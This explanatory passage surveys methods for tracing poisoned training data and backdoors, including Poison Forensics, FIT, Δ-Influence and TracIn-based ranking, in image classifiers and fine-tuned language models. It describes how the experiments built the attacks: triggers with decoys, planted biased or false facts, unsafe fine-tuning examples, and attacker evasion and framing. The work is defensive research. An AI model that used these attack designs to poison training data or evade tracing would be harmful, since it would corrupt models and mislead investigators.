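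They averaged the effects over the seeds and compared them with two estimates based on influence functions. LoRIF, their own method, compresses the gradients to handle very large models. Its rank correlation with the measured effects averaged 0.40 across 487 test passages, compared with 0.36 for LoGRA, an earlier method of the same kind. If the values are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.40 means that LoRIF put about 64% of pairs of passages in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Noise that remained after averaging over 50 seeds may account for some of the shortfall. The passages were ordinary ones chosen at random, so the test does not show how well LoRIF would rank poison with an unusually large effect.

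Retraining tests are infeasible for the largest models. For Apertus-70B, Li, Le and colleagues used a check that needs less compute. They took one more training step on the top-ranked examples and measured whether the target response became more probable. LoRIF also did better than LoGRA on this test, with an average increase of 0.39% compared with 0.18%. But an extra step on the finished model cannot replace retraining without the examples.

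## Tracing a wrong prediction back to the poisoned examples

Suppose the team in the invented example had never noticed the fifty strange images. It would know that the model labels a bird photo "dog", but not which of the 50,000 training images to leave out of a comparison run. It could not try every set of fifty, because there are about 10¹⁷⁰ of them.

Tracing methods start from the wrong prediction and search the training data for the examples that caused it. Researchers judge these methods by precision, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and recall, the share of poisoned examples that are flagged. Low precision leads the team to accuse innocent contributors, while a method with low recall can leave enough poison in the data to cause the same mistake again. The flagged examples are only suspects, so the team still has to test them.

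### Clearing the innocent data

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early method that treats every training example as suspect, then rules out large groups until only the poisoned examples should remain. The researchers worked with groups because a single poisoned example often has little effect alone. When they used influence functions to trace a simple backdoor on CIFAR-10, precision and recall both stayed below 69%. On ImageNet, with 1.3 million training photos, the influence calculation had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs.

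Their own method, also called Poison Forensics, has five steps:

1. For each training example, calculate the gradient that would push the model's output towards equal probabilities for all classes. This is roughly how the last layer's weights would move if the model forgot the example.
2. Sort the examples still under suspicion into two clusters with similar gradients.
3. For each cluster, fine-tune a copy of the model to forget it.
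4. Calculate the copy's loss on the target, using the wrong label. If the loss is no higher than before, clear the cluster.
5. Return to step 2 with the remaining examples, and stop when neither cluster passes the check.

The fine-tuning in step 3 minimises

Σ_{x in D₁} ℓ(F(x), u) + Σ_{(x, y) not in D₁} ℓ(F(x), y)

where D₁ is the cluster, F is the model and u stands for equal probabilities. The left-hand sum erases what the model learned from the cluster, and the right-hand sum preserves the rest.

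Forgetting innocent data should leave the model at least as confident in the attacker's label, because poison then makes up a larger share of the data it still fits. The average losses on CIFAR-10 show this pattern:

| Attack | Original model | After forgetting an innocent cluster | After forgetting a poisoned cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a yellow square as the trigger | 0.09 | 0.02 | 6.91 |
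| Clean-label attack on a single target | 0.61 | 0.39 | 8.81 |

A loss of 0.09 corresponds to a confidence of 0.91 in the attacker's label, and a loss of 6.91 to a confidence of 0.001.

Checking the loss instead of the label also helps when the poison is redundant. In the two-batch variant of the invented example, removing batch A leaves the label at "dog" but raises the loss for "dog" from 0.18 to 0.31, so the method would not clear batch A. The method is weaker at the first split. If both clusters contain poison, forgetting either one may raise the loss, in which case the search stops before clearing anything. Shan and colleagues treat that outcome as a sign of an ordinary error, so the method could mistake a poisoned prediction for an unpoisoned one.

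"Poison Forensics" tested six attacks in nine combinations of attack and data set. The attacks included a backdoor triggered by real eyeglasses in photos of faces, two clean-label attacks on single images and a backdoor in a malware classifier. The paper traced 1,000 wrong predictions for each combination, with average precision of at least 98.4% and average recall of at least 96.8%. Tracing one prediction took between two minutes and three and a half hours on a single GPU.

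Some of the poisoned examples that a tracing method misses may not matter, because a method for finding causes should miss examples that had almost no effect. In the eyeglasses attack, the method missed about 3% of the poisoned photos. Repeating the attack without those photos lowered its success rate by only 0.08%, while leaving out an equally large random set of poisoned photos lowered it by 1.02%.

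The difference in the amount of poison is a bigger concern. By default, the image backdoors made up 10% of the training data, a hundred times the share in the invented example. Fifty poisoned images among 50,000 would form a much smaller cluster, which might be harder to separate.

### Looking for extreme influence

In 2022, Hammoudeh and Lowd instead searched for individual examples with extreme influence. They observed that an ordinary prediction tends to depend weakly on many training examples, while a poisoned one depends strongly on unusually many. Their method, FIT (framework for identifying targets), measures influence with GAS, which compares the directions of gradients and ignores their size.

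FIT converts each training example's influence v_i on the chosen input into an anomaly score:

a_i = (v_i − median) / Q

Q measures how spread out the influences are. To calculate it, FIT takes the absolute difference between every pair of influences, sorts the differences from smallest to largest, picks the one about a quarter of the way up, and multiplies it by 2.22. If the influences follow a normal distribution, Q is close to their standard deviation.

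The median and Q are less simple than the mean and standard deviation, but poison distorts them less. In an invented example, seven clean images have influences of −0.03, −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and two poisoned images have influences of 0.30. The median is 0.01 and Q is 0.044, so each poisoned image gets an anomaly score of 6.5. With the mean and standard deviation, each would get only 1.7, because the poisoned images raise the mean to 0.07 and the standard deviation to 0.13. Extreme values can't move the median or Q arbitrarily far unless they make up about half of the data.

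FIT can also look for targets that nobody has reported. It ranks inputs by their κth-largest anomaly score, where the user chooses κ, so that one or two odd training examples are not enough to flag an input. In tests on four attacks, it identified the targets almost perfectly for three. For the fourth, a clean-label attack on photos, it ranked the true target first in about three out of four trials.

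Once the target is known, FIT tries to undo the attack:

1. Remove every training example whose anomaly score reaches a cutoff.
2. Retrain the model from its initial weights.
3. If the target still gets the wrong label, recalculate the scores, lower the cutoff if necessary, and repeat.

For each attack, Hammoudeh and Lowd picked targets at random and ran this procedure:

| Attack | Poison in the training data | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Change in accuracy |
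|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in speech recordings | 1% | 98.4% | 0.07% | 0.0 points |
| Backdoor in photos | 1.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% | −0.1 points |
| Poisoned film reviews | 0.07% | 99.6% | 0.02% | +0.2 points |
| Clean-label photos | 0.2% | 65.1% | 0.02% | 0.0 points |

None of the targets still received the attacker's label. In the clean-label attack, this required removing about 33 of the 50 poisoned photos and about five of the 24,950 clean ones. An earlier defence designed for that attack had removed 4.3% of the clean data on average. The 17 or so poisoned photos that remained were not enough to cause the original mistake by themselves, but they may have contributed to it.

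FIT also worked on attacks that used much less poison than the backdoors in the Poison Forensics tests. Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that FIT may fail when poison makes up a large share of the data, such as 10%, because the poisoned examples are then too common to be outliers. An investigator who doesn't know how much poison to expect could reasonably try both methods.

### Common labels attract blame

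Clean training data can also push a target towards the wrong label. If most of the training photos show dogs, they make "dog" a more likely answer for almost any input, including the bird photo. A tracing method may then attribute the wrong prediction to ordinary dog photos.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, tested this on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10 with 20,431 training images. They added a trigger to 10% of the images and made one of the larger classes the attacker's target label. Poison Forensics flagged all the poisoned images, but also 18.9% of the clean ones. At those rates, only about 37% of the flagged images were poisoned, compared with 98.4% in the original tests.

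GAS combined with a clustering step did about as badly and wrongly flagged 19.1% of the clean images. FIT might do better because it can limit comparisons to training examples with the same label, but this experiment did not test it.

To solve this problem, the researchers measure influence on a second input that the attacker did not target. They developed this method for federated learning, in which many participants, called clients, train a shared model without handing over their data. Each client trains a copy on its own data and sends the change in weights to a central server, which combines the changes. The server cannot inspect the training examples, so it tries to identify malicious clients instead.

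At saved checkpoints t, the server calculates client i's influence on the target x with the wrong label y:

s_i = −Σ_t α_t ∇ℓ(x, y; w_t) · g_{t,i}

Here w_t is the shared model's weights, α_t the step size and g_{t,i} the client's proposed change. This is TracIn with a client's update in place of a training example's gradient. The server then calculates a second score, s′_i, by replacing the target with random noise and keeping the label. The two scores separate three kinds of client:

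| Client | Influence on the target | Influence on random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | high | low |
| Honest, with many examples of the attacker's label | high | high |
| Honest, with few such examples | low | low |

The method groups clients with similar pairs of scores and flags as malicious the groups with high influence on the target but relatively low influence on the noise. Across three attacks and five data sets, with 20% of the clients malicious, it classified between 95% and 100% of clients correctly and never flagged more than 3.8% of the honest ones. When it used only the target score, it typically flagged about one in eight honest clients on CIFAR-10.

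The same idea works for individual training examples. On the unbalanced CIFAR-10 data, it reduced the share of clean images wrongly identified as poisoned from 18.9% to 0.8% and missed 0.5% of the poisoned images.

### Altering the target

Δ-Influence also makes two measurements, but it compares the target with altered versions of itself. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, start with an influence function for every training example. They then give the target a random label, blur, rotate or recolour the image, and calculate the influences again. For training example i and alteration j, the change is

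ΔInfl(i, j) = Infl(i, altered target j) − Infl(i, original target)

A poisoned example should lose much of its influence, because the alteration breaks the link between the target and the attacker's label. A clean example may also lose influence after one particular alteration, but it does not do so consistently. The method therefore makes many alterations and flags only the examples whose influence falls sharply after nearly all of them.

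Changing both the label and the image works better than changing either alone. For a CIFAR-10 backdoor triggered by a small patch, changing only the label found 97.5% of the poisoned examples at 4.0% precision, and changing only the image found 68.9% at 14.4% precision. Changing both found 99.1% at 17.6% precision.

Li, Li and colleagues tested three attacks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Witches' Brew is a clean-label attack on a single image, and the other two are backdoors:

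| Data set | Attack | Poisoned images | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Faint pattern over the whole photo | 500 | 100% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small patch | 500 | 99.1% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Witches' Brew | 500 | 19.4% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Faint pattern over the whole photo | 125 | 100% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small patch | 350 | 96.9% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Witches' Brew | 125 | 62.4% | 2.1% |

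In all six cases, retraining without the flagged images cut the attack's success rate to below 5%. None of the five other detection methods achieved this in more than three cases. But precision was low, so most of the flagged images were clean. Judging by the figures for Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, the method flagged about 97 poisoned images and 2,800 clean ones. That many false positives may be acceptable for repairing a model, but not for accusing the people who supplied the images.

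To test whether those 97 poisoned images were responsible, the researchers retrained the model without the flagged set, and the success rate of Witches' Brew fell to zero. When they instead removed the 80.6% of the poison that the method had missed, the attack still succeeded every time. They concluded that the detected images accounted for nearly all of the effect.

The second result shows that the 403 missed images were not necessary for the attack. The role of the 97 detected images is less clear, because the flagged set also contained the roughly 2,800 clean images, and removing those might have helped restore the right label. Two further runs would settle this, one removing only the 97 poisoned images and the other removing only the flagged clean images.

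The starting point of the search also matters. When Li, Li and colleagues started from a known poisoned training image instead of the misclassified target, they found only 8.4% of the Witches' Brew poison on CIFAR-10, and the attack still worked every time after retraining, though the same approach succeeded on CIFAR-100. If the attack is a backdoor, using more misclassified inputs can help. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, using five triggered photos instead of one raised the precision for the patch backdoor from 49.0% to 66.7%.

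*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) replaces influence with uncertainty. It scores a set S of training examples by how much less certain the target's output would be without them:

I(S) = H(f | D∖S) − H(f | D)

Here f is the output for the target, D is the training data and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The method approximates the network with a simpler statistical model, in which a set's score is half the natural logarithm of the ratio of f's variance without the set to its variance with the set. If removing a set quadruples the variance, the set's score is ½ ln 4, or about 0.69.

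Scoring whole sets avoids counting near-copies twice, unlike adding up individual scores. For large data sets, the method uses a faster approximation that picks examples one at a time, each for what it adds to those already picked. It could therefore skip near-copies of a poisoned image it has already found. The paper reports that the method retrieves planted images in controlled backdoor tests. But its scores do not depend on the training labels and have no sign, so they cannot show whether an image pushed the target towards "dog" or "bird".

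### Removing data until the prediction recovers

FIT's clean-up procedure continues until the model stops giving the target the wrong label, so it cannot fail. If the wrong label is "dog", the procedure will eventually remove every training image labelled "dog", leaving no examples from which the model could learn to choose that label. Hammoudeh and Lowd acknowledge that the clean-up is "guaranteed to succeed tautologically" once the target is known.

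Many ordinary predictions flip when a search removes a small, well-chosen set of training examples, so correcting a prediction by removing examples is not evidence that those examples were poison.

A search that retrains the model repeatedly can also succeed by chance. In the invented example, one of the eight models trained on all fifty suspect images still labelled the target "bird". A search that removed only irrelevant images and retrained with a new seed each time would therefore have about a one-in-eight chance of stopping in each round, and a 49% chance of stopping within five rounds. It would then report the removed images as the cause.

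A better test is to compare how much data the search has to remove for the target with how much it removes for unpoisoned predictions. Ordinary errors make the best controls, because the target is an error too. The team could use bird photos that last month's model already labelled "dog", since images that arrived this month cannot have caused those mistakes. The team should run the same search on each photo, with the same cutoffs and retraining limit.

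Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target prediction is corrected after the search removes 60 training images, while 19 ordinary errors each take between 90 and 700 removals to correct. If the target were also an ordinary error, it would have a one-in-twenty chance of needing the fewest removals. If the range for the 19 errors were instead 15 to 700, 60 removals for the target would be unremarkable.

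The team should match the controls to the target on log-odds and on how much the log-odds vary between seeds, because an error with log-odds of 0.1 will usually flip sooner than one with log-odds of 1.6, whatever caused it. It could also avoid the stopping rule by removing the fifty highest-ranked images for every photo and comparing the average fall in log-odds over several new seeds. Even a clear difference between the target and the controls would not rule out accidental labelling mistakes as the cause.

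Published tests include parts of this control. Shan and colleagues ran Poison Forensics on 100 ordinary errors from each of five data sets, and on 2,000 errors they had caused by altering the inputs to trained models. It correctly attributed none of them to poison. Making a model forget any large part of its training data tends to affect such errors, so the method could not rule out either cluster as the source and stopped.

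Jia and colleagues' method needs a separate check of this kind because its main rule always selects at least one group of clients as responsible for the error. The rule selects every group whose ratio of noise influence to target influence is no higher than the overall ratio for the groups under suspicion, and at least one group always meets that condition. The separate check is based on whether any groups have widely different noise and target influence scores. It correctly identified 96% of 50 attacked inputs and 98% of 50 ordinary errors. Neither study compared how much data the researchers had to remove to correct each kind of error.

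For a backdoor, other inputs with the same trigger provide independent evidence, because the search did not use them to decide when to stop. After Hammoudeh and Lowd cleaned the speech data using a single target, the backdoor's success rate across all targets fell from 100% to 4.7%. The photo backdoor's rate fell from 90.5% to 11.9%. These drops are much more informative than the target's recovery. An attack on a single image leaves no other triggered inputs to test, so the team would have to train new pairs of models, with and without the final set, from seeds the search had not used.

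### When attackers know the method

An attacker who expects an investigation may try to make the poison harder to trace. Shan and colleagues gave simulated attackers full knowledge of Poison Forensics and tested several ways of hiding from it. Hiding generally weakened the attacks. In one series of tests, the attack's success rate fell from over 99% to 28%, while Poison Forensics kept its precision and recall above 95%. With stronger disguises, the attack failed. Even when attackers poisoned half of the training data, precision remained above 95% and recall above 92%.

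FIT also held up fairly well. Hammoudeh and Lowd adapted the clean-label photo attack, which FIT had handled worst, to evade detection. FIT's score for ranking poison above clean data, where 1 is a perfect separation, fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and the target's average rank slipped from 1.16 to 1.28. The clean-up still restored every analysed prediction, but for one pair of classes it removed only 17.5% of the poison. Most of the poisoned examples may therefore stay hidden even when the attack is undone.

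In federated learning, Jia and colleagues found that their method missed more malicious clients as the attacks became weaker. It missed 10% of them when the attack worked on 55% of triggered inputs, and 35% when it worked on 20%. They argue that attackers therefore face a dilemma, because evading the method makes the attack less effective. This is less reassuring for an investigator who already has a wrong prediction to explain, because a weaker attack still causes some wrong predictions and is harder to trace.

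Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could also construct an error that leads their method to blame an innocent data supplier. They expect this to be harder than an ordinary attack, but they did not test it. Jia and colleagues likewise leave deliberately misleading inputs to future work. Hammoudeh and Lowd consider a related risk, that an attacker could cause the clean-up to delete good data. They suggest requiring a person to review the case once removals pass a set limit.

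High precision in tests without framing attempts doesn't show how often a method would accuse the wrong person if an attacker tried to frame someone. Shan and colleagues recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone acts on it, and that investigators rely on trustworthy records of where each training example came from. If an attacker can also alter those records, investigators could trace the images perfectly and still blame the wrong uploader.

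## Poisoned fine-tuning data and the outputs of language models

The bird photo had two possible labels, and each model gave it one score. A language model instead writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Because the answer has no single label that can flip, an investigator first has to decide which number to use to measure the behaviour.

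Sampling also adds randomness. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and most programs draw one at random according to those probabilities, so the same model can give one user a poisoned answer and the next user a normal one. Suppose a model recommends a certain product in 30% of its answers to a question, and a comparison run recommends it in 20%. With 100 answers from each model, the standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points, so the team could easily miss the effect or misjudge its size. Collecting more answers reduces this error, but only more training runs can average out the variation between seeds. Always choosing the most probable token removes the sampling noise, but then the output can stay the same even when the probabilities change a lot.

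An investigator with access to the model can compute the probability of a fixed response instead of sampling, but averaging the loss over all its tokens can hide a large change in one important token. If poison raises the probability of one decisive token in a 100-token response from 0.01 to 0.90, and changes nothing else, the average loss falls by only 0.045.

Language models are also harder to retrain. Developers first pretrain them on a huge collection of text, then fine-tune them on a much smaller set of examples. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *DATE-LM* that even approximate versions of leave-one-out testing need hundreds of training runs, which is infeasible for large models. Most of the evidence therefore comes from fine-tuning, often with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The main experiments used models with one to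 nine billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial models.

### Four measures of the same answer

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li and colleagues compared four choices for the behaviour, one part of their three-part specification of influence. They used ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and trained models to write an explanation followed by an answer such as "B". The four measures were:

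- response loss, the average loss over the whole response;
- explanation loss, the average over the explanation only;
- answer logit, the model's raw score for the answer letter;
- answer margin, the lead of that score over the best competing letter.

In the test of corrupted responses, which used 5,000 training examples and three seeds, the answer measures worked better for wrong answers and explanation loss worked better for mismatched explanations. This pattern held for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. An investigator who doesn't know which part of the response the attacker changed should therefore try more than one measure, and correct for multiple comparisons.

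The choice of loss matters for the training examples as well as for the answer under investigation. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so that the planted documents were the only possible source of the model's answers. They then traced each answer back to its documents. For a token with probability p, the gradients of the ordinary loss and of the negative log-odds are related by

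∇(−ln p) = (1 − p) ∇(−ln[p/(1 − p)])

At p = 0.99, the ordinary gradient is a hundredth of the other gradient. A token that states the planted fact can therefore contribute almost nothing to the calculation because the model has learned it well. This is the low-loss penalty that Hammoudeh and Lowd described, applied to single tokens.

In one test with 50 documents per fact and many irrelevant documents worded like the question, a simple gradient comparison recovered 1% of the right documents. Switching to log-odds raised this to 35%, counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 30%, and doing both raised it to 100%. The standard methods got worse as the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, with recall falling from about 90% to below 10% for TRAK and from 70% to 45% for a method based on influence functions. Keyword search did well throughout because the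 documents and questions shared unusual words. An investigator should try it before more elaborate methods, although an attacker can defeat it by rewording the documents.

### A backdoor that needs two conditions

In their backdoor test, Li and colleagues gave every question a heading, either "Review Set" or "Practice Set". The trigger was a note, added to some questions, that a "calibration protocol" was active. The training data contained 4,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned ones and 500 decoys. The poisoned examples had the review heading, the trigger and a wrong answer. The decoys had the practice heading, the trigger and the right answer, so a method that only searched for the trigger would flag both.

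After two passes through the data, Qwen3-8B gave the attacker's answer to 80.9% of new review questions that contained the trigger. Its accuracy stayed at about 94% on review questions without the trigger and on practice questions that contained it.

The researchers then ranked the training examples with four gradient-based methods. The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve, where 1 means that all the poison ranks first and random order scores about 0.1:

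| Method | Response loss | Explanation loss | Answer logit | Answer margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| TracIn | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| TRAK | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| LESS | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

Explanation loss was useless because the attacker had left the explanations correct and changed only the final letter. Response loss averages the loss on that letter with the loss on all the explanation's tokens. With TracIn, response loss worked for some seeds but not others (standard deviation 0.22), whereas the answer logit worked for all three seeds.

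The other methods did poorly even with a good measure. LESS, a version of TracIn for language models, did little better than chance here, although it compares only the directions of gradients, a change that helped a lot in Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests. The best method also varied by model. TracIn with the answer logit scored 0.86 on Gemma but 0.46 on Llama, where the backdoor worked only 49% of the time.

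The question and answer used in the analysis have to match the incident exactly. When Li and colleagues kept the trigger in the question but measured the score of the correct letter instead of the wrong one, TracIn's result fell from 0.87 to 0.06. When they measured the wrong letter but left the trigger out of the question, it was 0.31. An investigator who has only a paraphrase of the user's prompt may therefore be missing the trigger.

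### Removing the 500 highest-ranked examples

To test whether the examples they had found caused the answers, the researchers removed the 500 highest-ranked ones and retrained Qwen3-8B with the same seed and settings. In comparison runs, they instead removed 500 random examples, all the poison, all the decoys, or 500 clean examples.

| 500 examples removed | Share of the poison removed | Attack success after retraining |
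|---|---|---|
| Random | 11% | 80.9% |
| Clean examples | 0% | 80.5% |
| Decoys with the trigger | 0% | 81.1% |
| Top of gradient similarity, answer logit | 22% | 79.5% |
| Top of TracIn, response loss | 50% | 56.3% |
| Top of TracIn, answer margin | 75% | 5.1% |
| Top of TracIn, answer logit | 84% | 5.3% |
| All the poison | 100% | 5.0% |

This is strong evidence that the poison caused the attacker's answers. The decoys are a good placebo because they contain the same trigger phrase, and removing them changed nothing. The attack succeeded 80.9% of the time with the poison and 5.0% of the time without it. By Tian and Pearl's limits, if the model gives the attacker's answer to a triggered question drawn at random from the test, the probability that it would not have done so without the poison is between 0.94 and 1.

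The effect is far from proportional to the number of poisoned examples removed. Removing 22% of them had little effect, while removing 75% worked as well as removing all of them. The backdoor stopped forming somewhere between about 390 and 125 remaining examples. An investigator who removed a hundred poisoned examples and saw no change could wrongly conclude that the whole batch was harmless.

One result in the same experiment shows how a single retraining run can mislead. The top 500 examples from LESS with response loss contained only 11% of the poison, no more than a random selection, yet the backdoor's average success rate fell to 62% after retraining without them. The standard deviation across the three seeds was 29 points, which suggests that one of the models learned the backdoor only weakly for some other reason. Someone who had trained only that model might have concluded that LESS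 had found the cause.

### What a 20% shortlist establishes

Some poisoned data changes the opinions a model expresses rather than its answers to exam questions. Panda and colleagues tested f-influence, their measure of how easily one can tell training with an example from training without it, on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024. They started with LIMA, a set of about 1,000 instructions with carefully written responses, and added 50 biased instructions about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion. A typical one asked for two of Biden's diplomatic initiatives, and the response named them, then added that critics saw them as "more about optics than effective change".

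The shift was measured with ten two-choice questions per topic, each offering a favourable and an unfavourable statement. This format makes the model's opinion close to a label, but the choice may not reflect what the model writes in response to an open question. Negative answers rose by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion compared with a model trained on clean LIMA, which is at most four and six extra negative answers out of ten. The comparison also lacks a placebo, such as 50 neutral instructions about Biden, to separate the effect of the bias from that of the topic.

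Panda and colleagues then ranked the training examples by their influence on the test answers. The top 20% of their ranking contained more than 60% of the biased instructions about Biden, compared with 44% for LESS and an expected 20% for a random ranking. These are averages over three training runs.

The full training set had about 1,100 examples, so the shortlist had about 220. A little over 30 of those were biased instructions about Biden, or about one in seven, which is three times their share of the full set. A reviewer would find poison much faster by reading the shortlist than by reading examples at random. But the reviewer would miss some 20 biased instructions outside the shortlist, and most of the examples on it would not be poison.

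The ranking does not show that the shortlisted examples shifted the answers, because recall only measures how many planted examples rank highly. The planted set as a whole probably did shift them, judging by the comparison with the clean model. Testing the shortlist would require retraining without it and comparing the result with retraining without 220 random examples. A clear effect would not show whether the biased instructions or the other examples on the list were responsible, and no effect might mean only that the 20 planted examples left in the data were enough to shift the answers.

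Panda and colleagues also report that their scores varied 64% less between seeds, on average, than those of LESS. A stable ranking is easier to use, but it can still be wrong. Their example of the method's advantage is a subtly biased story about Biden's childhood, which their method ranked in the top 10% and LESS missed. The difference came from a few extreme readings, and chance distorts extreme readings the most.

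### Planting false facts

Jiao and colleagues planted false facts in training data and also retrained without them for comparison. They chose 20 pairs of names or words, such as Microsoft and Google, and replaced one with the other in half of the training examples where it was the answer. With 3,000 unrelated facts added, the training set had 5,473 examples. Llama-3.1-8B then gave the planted false answer to 43.6% of held-out questions, compared with 1.9% when trained without any facts about these names, altered or not. Two smaller models gave the planted answer 9.1% and 13.6% of the time.

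For the retraining test, the researchers kept only the questions to which a model had given the false answer in all five rounds of sampling. They removed the ten highest-ranked training examples for each name, retrained, and measured how often the false answers survived:

| Method used for the ranking | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 17.9% | 22.2% | 27.3% |
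| Similarity of internal representations | 13.3% | 28.3% | 20.2% |
| Gradient dot product | 17.0% | 24.1% | 32.5% |
| Gradient direction (cosine) | 12.7% | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| LESS | 12.4% | 14.8% | 23.0% |

The rates started at 100% because of how the researchers chose the questions, and this makes every method seem to have done well. A model retrained on exactly the same data would also lose some of these false answers, just as borderline photos change labels between seeds, and the published results include no run with random examples removed. Another reason for doubt is that the removals were small. The training set had an average of about 60 altered examples for each pair, so removing ten took out at most a sixth of them. In Li and colleagues' experiment, removing a larger share of the poison had almost no effect.

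The differences between methods are more informative, since all of them were tested on the same questions. On Llama-3.1-8B, gradient direction and representation similarity each ranked about 63% of the altered examples in the top 50, yet the false answers survived 1.0% of the time after removal based on one method and 20.2% after removal based on the other. The methods may have ranked different altered examples at the very top, or the retraining runs may have differed by chance.

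A companion test on unsafe responses shows how large such differences can be. The researchers added 70 unsafe examples to 10,000 harmless ones and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the mix. The model gave unsafe responses to 60% of the test prompts, compared with 56% after fine-tuning on the harmless examples alone. Representation similarity identified the unsafe examples almost perfectly, but when the researchers removed the 30 examples it ranked highest and retrained, the rate rose to 74%. The whole unsafe set had raised the rate by only 4 points, so removing part of it is unlikely to explain a 14-point increase.

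### Interventions that barely change the model

Two studies from 2026 found that removing supposedly influential examples often does little to change a model's behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* examined whether four open models admit that a question has no known answer. The researchers used influence functions to rank the fine-tuning examples, then either deleted or counted twice the 2.5% that supposedly did most to encourage or discourage this behaviour. They retrained the models with the data in a fixed order and compared the results with those from making the same changes to random examples. Neither deleting the examples nor giving them extra weight reliably moved the behaviour in the predicted direction.

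Rewriting the responses of the same examples had strong and lasting effects. In a further test on OLMo2-7B, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* measured how well the model refused harmful requests. On one benchmark, the original model scored 0.937. Deleting the examples that supposedly encouraged refusal raised the score slightly, to 0.947, when it should have lowered it. Rewriting their responses to comply with requests lowered the score to 0.514. Making the same change to random examples lowered it to 0.677, so more than half of the fall came from the new responses, regardless of which examples the method had picked.

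Rewriting a training example's response gives someone investigating poison different information from deleting the example. Rewriting shows how the example could affect the model with another response, which is close to what an attacker does, but not how the original response affected it.

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee reported similar difficulties with OLMo 3 in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version on 25,000 examples and studied seven habits that appeared, including using bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each habit, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that various methods ranked as most responsible, then retrained the model. For every habit except refusing harmful requests, this generally worked no better than removing random examples. Only about 0.2%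 of the documents told anyone that their feelings or concerns were valid, yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model say this less often.

The same methods did much better when the researchers planted a cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on such advice can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They then removed 6,000 examples chosen in different ways:

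| How they chose the 6,000 | Share of risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 71% | 12.2% |
| Similar changes in internal activity | 68% | 6.1% |
| A probe trained to recognise the behaviour | 76% | 2.7% |
| A language model reading each example | 97% | 0% |
| Source labels | 100% | 0% |

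Influence functions removed slightly more of the risky examples than the method in the next row, but the misaligned answers fell by much less. Either influence functions removed less important examples, or one retrained model per row is too few to compare the methods reliably. Having a language model read the examples worked best, since bad financial advice is easy to recognize. This would work less well on poisoned examples that look harmless individually.

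### Taught and elicited behaviour

Rosser and Lee suggest that fine-tuning can teach a model a new behaviour or elicit one that it learned in earlier training. Their evidence for the second is that training on coding problems alone also produced most of the habits. If almost any fine-tuning data makes a model act like an assistant, and politeness and balanced answers come with that role, then no small set of examples is needed to produce them. Refusal did not increase after training on coding problems alone, and it was the one habit that the team could clearly filter out.

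This explains much of the apparent conflict. Nothing else in Li and colleagues' data could have trained Qwen3-8B to give wrong answers under a particular heading with a particular note, so removing the poison removed the behaviour. The opinions about Biden are a less clear case, because pretraining data already contains plenty of criticism of politicians. Fine-tuning the base model on unrelated clean data is a useful control. If the suspicious behaviour still appears, the suspect set was not necessary for it.

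A model's behaviour can be traced to its training data even when no attacker was involved. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traced a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 to contaminated preference data, in which each example marks one of two responses as better. Removing the examples it identified reduced the behaviour by 63%, and switching which response they marked as better reduced it by 78%. Removing selected data can also affect broad skills. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used influence estimates to find sentences linked to particular points of grammar, and removing them lowered accuracy more than matched random removals did in all 75 pairs of models. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) trained small models from scratch and found that influential examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the feature under study.

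The estimates also cause part of the mismatch, because they assume small changes and can fail when many examples train the model to do the same thing. Even if removing 2.5% of the data has little effect, the selected examples may still have contributed to the behaviour.

Clean examples can also be part of the cause. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples may fail to create a backdoor when a model trains on them alone, but create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task. If every training example contains both the trigger and the bad behaviour, the model can't learn that the behaviour depends on the trigger. Clean examples without the trigger provide the contrast. A normal result from fine-tuning on the suspect examples alone therefore doesn't rule them out as a cause. The test has to remove the suspect examples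 and keep the rest of the training data.
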